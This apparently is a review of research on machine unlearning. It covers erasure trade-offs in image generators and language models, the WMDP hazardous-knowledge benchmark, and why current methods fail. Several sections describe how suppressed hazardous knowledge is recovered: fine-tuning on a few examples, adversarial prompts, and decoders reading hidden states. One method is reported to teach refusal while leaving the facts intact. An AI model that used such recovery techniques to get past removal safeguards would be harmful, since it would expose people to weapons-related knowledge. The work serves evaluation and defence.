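Wang and colleagues tested whether unlearning a concept damages neighbouring ones. They applied 13 unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, with five target concepts (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle), and a separate classifier labelled the images. The table gives averages for six of the methods. The last two columns compare the classifier's accuracy on other concepts with its accuracy on the original model's images.

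| Method | How it changes the model | Target gone | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Formula for new weights | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning of selected neurons | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| CPE | Training of small added gates | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| RECE | Formula, plus a search for ways to bring the target back | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
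| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

On average, none of the 13 methods removed the target from more than 90 per cent of images while keeping more than 80 per cent of the neighbours. Twelve of them kept over 85 per cent of the unrelated concepts, so the damage fell mainly on the neighbours. Overlap would produce that pattern, but noise in every parameter should hurt unrelated concepts too.

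The results for single targets also depend on overlap, though less than the theorem suggests. Wang and colleagues added five more targets and tested four methods on them. At least one method passed both thresholds for castles and snakes, the two targets with the lowest κ, but none did for the other targets. On the added targets, though, the average share of neighbours kept fell only from 65.0 per cent for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 per cent for cars (κ = 0.83). The choice of method made a much bigger difference. For castles, one method kept 98 per cent of the neighbours and STEREO kept 32 per cent.

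They also measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. The shift was 76 for castles and between 233 and 257 for the four animals, almost exactly proportional to κ. However, this close fit depends on the layer used to estimate κ, which was not the layer where they measured the shifts. At the layer where they measured the shifts, they estimated κ as 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, yet the shift for cats was three times as large.

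On SDXL, a larger model of the same type, one method damaged neighbours more as κ rose across three targets. Wang and colleagues could not test this relationship on FLUX, a transformer that processes text and image together, because their substitute for κ was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. Erasure still damaged neighbours on FLUX, where ESD kept 36 to 41 per cent of them, compared with 95 to 99 per cent of the unrelated concepts. Language models are also transformers, so the role of κ remains untested on the architecture most like theirs.

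### What would carry over to text

Wang and colleagues suggest only that similar trade-offs may arise in language models. The displacement step seems likely to carry over, since RMU already works by pushing activations away from their original positions. Defining the regions would be harder because a single answer about viruses can mix harmless and dangerous sentences, whereas a classifier can tell whether an image contains a horse.

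The smoothness step is the least secure. Wang and colleagues estimated L by giving different prompts to the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one. A language model also writes one word at a time, so a small shift that changes an early word can change the whole answer. That would make L very large, and the lower limit on γ shrinks as L grows. If Ronchetti is right that dual-use pairs separate in later layers, κ would probably depend on the layer.

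A definition based on losses would avoid activations. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines the "retain conflict" of a single token in the forget set as the smallest drop in performance on the retained data needed to forget that token completely. If a token has no conflict, the model can forget it without any drop. But the conflict is hard to measure, because computing it takes a full optimisation of the model's parameters for every token.

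The theorem in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* concerns weights and covers models that handle both images and text. Let g be the drop in the score on the target knowledge that counts as forgetting. Let K be the most that this score can change for each unit of distance that the weights move, and let a be the steepest rate at which a small change could improve the kept knowledge. If every change to the weights also carries a penalty of at least μ/2 times its squared length, forgetting costs the kept knowledge at least

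μg²/(2K²) − ag/K.

The result applies when this number is positive. With g = 1, K = 1, μ = 0.2 and a = 0.02, the cost is at least 0.08. The formula does not include the number of documents or parameters, but the penalty assumption already builds in entanglement. The paper calls this assumption strong, and it cannot hold exactly for a transformer, because doubling an attention head's value weights and halving its output weights moves the parameters a long way without changing what the model does.

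In the same paper's experiments, fine-tuned knowledge about invented people and landmarks dropped sharply within the first pass of unlearning, while pretrained knowledge of real people and landmarks declined much more slowly.

### Six models with the same data

Researchers can now control entanglement during training, which provides direct evidence from language models. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They used a method by Shilov and colleagues that sends flagged articles, here those on biology, into a small reserved part of the network (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer). They switched the method on for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps, which separated biology from everything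 else to different degrees. They did not delete the reserved part afterwards.

The distance between the models' internal signals for biology and for other articles grew on three measures as the number of steps increased. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent. Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with several settings and five random seeds each, and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting.

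A weighted form of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage to performance on the retained articles in the most separated models as in the most entangled one. RMU gave the same ratio, although its damage was tiny in every model. The third method, which trains on the retained articles while pushing the weights away from their starting values, did about 1.3 times as much damage in the entangled model as in the separated ones, with overlapping error margins. Gradient ascent also did about a quarter as much damage in the most separated models to knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which none of the methods tried to protect.

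All six models had the same number of parameters, and the biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text for each. A capacity formula therefore gives the same result for all six unless the difference between them changes constants such as the curvature of the loss.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training method may also change other properties of the model. For example, it may confine biology knowledge to a few units, which could make that knowledge easier to remove even if its signals still overlapped with others. They also trained only one model at each level of separation. Still, the experiment isolates the cause better than any earlier study of entanglement, because only the model changes.

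### Smaller requests and different subjects

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the unlearning request. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, unlearned hazardous biology from a 7-billion-parameter model with RMU, using either the whole forget set or a random 5 per cent of it. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 64.7 per cent to 30.5 per cent with the full set and 28.0 per cent with the small one. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5 per cent to 57.5 and 56.7 per cent respectively. The small set needed more passes, but it lowered both scores by about as much as the full set.

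This is not a clean test of deletion capacity, because the theorems are about the number of examples whose influence must be removed, and neither run was designed to match a retrained model. Pal and colleagues traced most of the forgetting to a few keywords that recur throughout the forget set. But the result does show that the number of documents a developer submits is a poor guide to the harm.

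Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, varied the subject of the forget set while keeping its size fixed. They drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from ten subject areas on Wikipedia. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forget set, by 3.8 on other passages about the same subject and by 2.4 on passages about different subjects. In a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively.

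Su and colleagues used a statistical model to predict this damage before unlearning anything. The model explained about 80 per cent of the variation in relative damage on subjects that were not used to fit it. Its most useful predictors described how the forgotten text related to the tested text, such as how similar they were in meaning.

Overlap does not explain all of the damage, however. Deleting 50 passages from a large corpus and retraining would hardly change a model, so a method that more than doubles perplexity on unrelated subjects does damage that the deletion does not require. NPO and a third method had much weaker effects, multiplying perplexity even on the forget set by at most 1.65.

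### Facts with many connections

Entanglement can also change how much of the target knowledge survives unlearning. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They built a network linking people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. They scored each question higher the more entities it named and the closer those entities were to the central figures in the network.

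Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with a correlation between score and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then tried two unlearning methods. WHP, which retrains a model to give generic continuations in place of the original facts, lowered the correlation to 0.16 to 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers made the correlation negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

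Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact depends on parameters it shares with many other facts in the forget set. Gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly, so the connections that once helped the model recall the fact now concentrate the damage. WHP hides the answer but leaves the connections in place. If this explanation is right, entanglement can make a fact harder or easier to remove, depending on the unlearning method.

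They tested this by rewriting questions to name more entities without changing their meaning. Recall rose from 11 to 69 per cent after WHP and fell from 13 to 4 per cent after gradient ascent. But the score depends on the wording of the question as much as on the model's knowledge. Naming another character gives the model a hint, which may be why recall rose after WHP.

Another result fits poorly with the reversal. Questions that appealed to authority, such as a request from a school records official, had the highest average scores, so a negative correlation would suggest lower recall after gradient ascent. Instead, their recall was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than that of the plain questions in all eight combinations. The reversed correlations are also weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in recall. The study measures what survives of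 the forgotten facts, so it is only indirect evidence about damage to the knowledge a developer wants to keep.

### Keeping medicine while removing harm

One reply to the dual-use objection is that models trained on filtered data, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, keep their general ability. A model that never learned the hazardous material has no structure shared between hazardous and benign knowledge for a later edit to break, so the overlap theorem doesn't apply to it.

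That answers the claim that removing a hazard must make a model worse in general, but the objection is mainly about subjects close to the hazard. A vaccine researcher cares about virology, which makes up a small part of any general test. The filter by Rathi and Radford spared subjects outside biology and medicine, which leaves open how much a filter harms a model's knowledge within those fields. The wider filter by Shilov and colleagues suggests that this harm can be real, since learning one subject helps a model learn neighbouring ones.

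Ronchetti edits a trained model while trying to preserve harmless knowledge from the same field. The method runs harmless questions from that field through the model, finds the directions in which their activations vary most, and allows only weight changes that have no effect along those directions. In the edited layers, about 8 per cent of the dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation, which left most dimensions available for edits. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, with perfect accuracy on the matching harmless questions. On a Gemma model of the same size, the share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. So it may be possible to edit harmful knowledge and spare harmless knowledge even when their activations lie close together, but the room to do so differs from model to model.

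### Counting examples or measuring overlap

The evidence on damage fits the overlap explanation better than the explanation based on counts and dimensions. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the damage changed about fourfold while the sizes of the request, the dataset and the model stayed the same. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, a twentyfold change in the number of submitted documents hardly affected the damage. None of these language-model methods adds the calibrated noise behind the √d term in the capacity formulas, so that term cannot explain the damage they cause.

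That does not refute the dimension-based bounds. A developer who wanted a certificate would still have to accept damage from the noise, on top of any damage from overlap. None of these experiments varied the number of parameters while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show how either kind of damage grows with model size.

The overlap-based bounds are also less well established than the pattern they describe. The activation theorem limits how far activations move, not what the model can do, and the weight theorem assumes the entanglement it is meant to explain. Neither theorem yet lets a developer calculate how much knowledge of vaccine research a model must lose when knowledge of a dangerous virus is removed.

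## Do current methods fail because of a limit or because of their design?

A developer might accept some damage to neighbouring subjects if the hazardous knowledge were gone, but in most tests a little further training brings much of it back. One explanation is that any method that uses much less computation than retraining will leave knowledge behind. The deletion theorems suggest roughly this trade-off. The other explanation is that researchers designed the common methods to lower a test score, not to match the reference model. In that case, their failures are weak evidence about what a better method could do.

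### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

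A public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the questions cover material that leads up to it, resembles it or forms a part of it. For example, questions about published research on making viruses more transmissible stand in for questions about designing new viruses. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

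### How the common methods work

Gradient ascent trains the model in reverse on the forget set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, explain that this simple form often harms general ability because many of the words in the forget set have nothing to do with the target knowledge. A common variant, gradient difference, therefore also trains normally on retained text, and minimises

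−(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retained text).

RMU instead pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards random values, and keeps its activations for harmless text close to those of the original model.

Xu and colleagues express most methods in this family as a weighted sum of a forgetting loss, a loss on retained data and an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. None of these terms measures the distance to the reference model. The ascent term also has no lowest value, so the method has no natural stopping point.

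RMU can leave a model worse at predicting hazardous text than a reference model that never trained on it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the text to forget and about 100-fold on related text to keep, but did not change on general text. If perplexity on the text to forget started at 10, it ended near 100,000, which is close to guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A model that had never read any virology would do far better because it would still know English.

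### Knowledge that comes back

Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple classifiers applied to the model's activations could recover the knowledge that RMU had removed. Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues found that it could be recovered. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU had lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Further training on only five harmless examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4 per cent. The model answered roughly 400 more questions correctly, far more than five such examples could teach, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

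Newer methods have replaced those of 2024 at the top of the benchmark. *SAUL* (2026) compares four on Zephyr, all tuned to score about 25 per cent on WMDP, which is no better than guessing. Three scored about 54 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fourth, designed to resist relearning, scored only 41 per cent.

A score near guessing does not mean that the knowledge is gone. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that NPO lowered the same model's accuracy on the biology questions to 26 per cent, and that three passes of further training on forget-set samples raised it to 51 per cent. The original benchmark includes no such test, so *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends it with attempts to extract the removed information and with harmless questions close to the hazardous ones.

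### Little in the output, much inside

A language model's layers turn the prompt into a hidden state, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. A final table of weights, the decoder, turns the hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving the hidden state in some direction v raises all the scores by almost the same amount, the probabilities barely depend on where the hidden state lies along v.

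Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into two bounds. Let S be the sensitive content, such as the right answer to a question, and let μ be the hidden state's average position along v for a given S. Let τ be the size of the random variation around that average. Let ε be the largest amount by which any word's score departs from the common shift for each unit moved along v (this is unrelated to the ε of the unlearning guarantee). Then

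information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information about S in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ),

where the second line takes the prompt as given. Var(μ) is the variance of μ, and N(μ) is its entropy power, which equals the variance if μ follows a bell curve.

Suppose μ is normally distributed with variance 100, τ is 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state contains at least 3.3 bits about S, enough to pick out one answer from ten, while the output contains at most 0.014 bits. The first bound depends on the layers and the second on the decoder, so a method could remove all information about S from the output without changing what the hidden state contains.

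The theorem proves that this can happen, but not that any existing method does it. It also assumes random variation that does not depend on the prompt. A transformer's hidden state is a fixed function of its prompt, so the bounds strictly apply only to an idealised model with added noise.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of each unlearned model to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained the decoders on 80 per cent of the forget questions and tested them on the rest. On three benchmarks, the decoders recovered substantial information that no longer appeared in the models' own outputs. For example, a model unlearned with NPO gave the wrong year for a party described in a news article, but a decoder reading one of its later layers gave the right one. On the WMDP biology questions, three methods had almost no leakage in their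 outputs, yet the decoders still recovered hazardous content. RMU had the best multiple-choice score of the methods compared, but it leaked more through the decoders than NPO and SimNPO did.

They then built PARS, a method that trains the model to defeat such decoders. The table shows results on news articles that a 7-billion-parameter model had learned through fine-tuning. Relearning here means 75 more training steps on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. Higher scores mean the model remembers more.

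| Method | Word-for-word recall, unlearned | Word-for-word recall, relearned | Factual recall, unlearned | Factual recall, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

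After relearning, PARS had the lowest scores on both measures, but word-for-word recall still rose from almost nothing to nearly half its original level.

### Refusing without forgetting

In October 2026, Ronchetti found a similar gap between behaviour and knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 17.92 per cent of direct hazardous requests before unlearning and 1.54 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent, a difference of 26 questions out of 1,987.

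The method seems to have strengthened the model's habit of refusing. It raised refusals on the three models that already refused some hazardous requests, but a fourth model that answered almost all of them before unlearning still did afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal and leaves the facts in place. Someone who could narrow a problem to a few options could still use the model to choose between them.

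On a model called Granite, the same method did lower the cybersecurity score, from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent.

### When the test supplies the answers

Some of these tests may exaggerate what a model has kept. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that further training and adversarial prompts can put new information into a model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It also got better at questions about the other authors, whom it had never encountered, because the benchmark's questions share patterns.

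They make a similar case about adversarial prompts. A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimate that recording enough answers to score 55 per cent on the WMDP biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain them. But the attack they examined tuned its prompt on fewer than ten questions, which would not have supplied the answers to the others.

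Their direct test is more persuasive. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the test questions until it memorised them, then tuned a prompt on that model. The same prompt raised the score of the ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. A prompt can therefore improve a score without recovering suppressed knowledge.

Measured forgetting also depends on the form of the answer. One WMDP biology question asks which animal researchers used in a study of kidney failure. An evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, or check whether it writes "rats". With an adversarial prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when evaluated by letter probabilities but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write out its answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate forgetting.

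The table of news results supports part of this critique. After relearning, the models treated with gradient difference and SimNPO recalled the articles word for word better than the original model had, so at least some of that recall must have come from the further training. The same doubt applies to the new decoders, which were trained on most of the forgotten answers before being tested on the rest. The critique is much weaker against the 2024 result, because five harmless examples contain too little information to explain it.

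A control model can separate the knowledge a model kept after unlearning from what it learns from the test examples. *SHRED* (2026) gives the same 40 examples to an unlearned model and to a retrained model that never saw the forget set. If the unlearned model recovers more of the knowledge than the retrained model does, the difference was probably still in its weights.

This comparison is also the right one under the (ε, δ) guarantee, which covers every set of possible models, including the set that would reach a given score after a given amount of further training. If 1 per cent of retrained models would reach a dangerous score after such training, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at most about 2.7 per cent of unlearned models would. A method that met the guarantee would therefore resist relearning almost as well as the reference model, and methods that do much worse are far from meeting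 it.

### Why gradient ascent moves the wrong way

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient ascent can fail to reach the reference model even on simple problems. This happens because the forget set and the retain set are statistically dependent, meaning they share some of the same information.

The simplest case is a forget set chosen at random. The reference model has never seen those examples, so they are like new test data. If the set has |U| examples, the chance that the reference model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2|U|t²). For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 per cent. Gradient ascent is designed to lower accuracy on the forget set, so it pushes the model away from the reference model.

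The same thing can happen in a convex problem. Suppose a model has one weight w and every training example has the loss e^(−w), so a larger w is better. A penalty of 0.05w² keeps w from growing for ever, and training settles at about 1.75. If someone deletes a tenth of the examples, retraining gives 1.75 again, because the remaining examples teach the same lesson. Gradient difference instead minimises

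e^(−w) − e^(−w) + 0.05w².

The first two terms cancel and only the penalty remains, so w goes to 0, even though leaving the model unchanged would have been a perfect deletion.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that in a range of less extreme cases, the original model lies between the reference model and the point ascent moves toward. The first step therefore moves away from the reference model, so stopping early does not help. For neural networks, they give a small non-convex example in which the combined method settles in a worse local minimum of the loss, and later training on the retain set cannot move it out.

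They also tested image classifiers by comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. A few runs on easy forget sets appeared to work, but only with the right step size and stopping point, which a developer could not identify without the retrained models. They exempt certified methods from this criticism because those methods are not designed to worsen performance on the forget set.

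This analysis judges gradient ascent as a method for deleting examples. A developer removing a hazardous subject wants the model to do badly on it, so a low score on the forget set is not a failure in itself. But hazardous and harmless biology overlap, so ascent on one works against training on the other.

### Training a new model on the old one's answers

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. They trained a reference model on the English alone.

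First they tested whether copying the reference model's behaviour is enough. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the reference model's in both languages, but it still relearned Korean much faster than the reference model did. When they trained a new model from random weights to match the same outputs, it relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Two models with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ greatly in what their weights hold.

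In practice, a developer has no reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU, to suppress the Korean, then trained new models on the suppressed models' outputs, a technique called distillation. The new models resisted relearning much better than the suppressed models, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Very little of the knowledge that remains in the old model's hidden states but hardly affects its outputs passes to the new one.

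Distillation also avoids the need to find the full concept set. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, because the suppressed model's outputs already showed what to leave out of the rest. But any weakness in the suppression carries over to the distilled model. In a second task, which was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, RMU balanced removal and retention less well than another method, and the model distilled from the RMU-suppressed one was less robust.

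Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly. The starting point for the new model is

(1 − α) · (suppressed weights) + αβ · (random noise),

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning and costs more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

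These experiments made the method's task easier because, like the Spanish test by Shilov and colleagues, they targeted a second language instead of a branch of biology, and because Korean made up half of the training data. The results on WMDP were less clear. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, partial damage and distillation consistently improved resistance to relearning, but MMLU scores were 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much data as was used in pretraining.

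### Cost or design

Much of the failure of gradient ascent and RMU comes from their design. Their loss functions do not train the model to match the reference model, and even matching its outputs exactly leaves knowledge in the old weights. Design changes also help similar methods. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a modified version of a method regained less knowledge after further training than the unmodified version, at the same level of forgetting and with similar performance on general text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance to relearning depends on which weights an edit moves as well as how far it moves them. If a limit on removal alone explained the failures, such changes would make little difference.

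Those gains are hard to compare because researchers usually test their own new methods against older ones. Some also use benchmarks, such as TOFU, that first add the knowledge by fine-tuning. *RepSelect* (2026) warns that tests on inserted knowledge may overestimate robustness.

The case for a trade-off is that the more robust methods reduce the model's capability or need a lot of compute. The relearning-resistant method in the *SAUL* comparison lost about 13 points on MMLU relative to the others, and distillation needed most of the compute of retraining. The theory broadly supports this. Resumed training has a large deletion capacity because it uses the whole retain set, while methods with less information are subject to the forget-only impossibility results and the dependence on training order.

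But the theorems set no minimum amount of computation for removing a subject from a transformer, since they limit only how many examples a method can delete with given information. The curve that Lee and colleagues measured shows how much computation one method needs, and a better method could need less. A method that used little computation would refute the trade-off reading if further training restored no more hazardous knowledge to its model than the same training gave a model pretrained on filtered data. None of the methods tested here has met this condition.

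The cost also depends on whether the developer already planned to distil the model. Companies often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning before that step adds little cost. Based on Lee and colleagues' small-scale results, a developer who wants to keep the full-sized model would save only 20 to 40 per cent compared with retraining.
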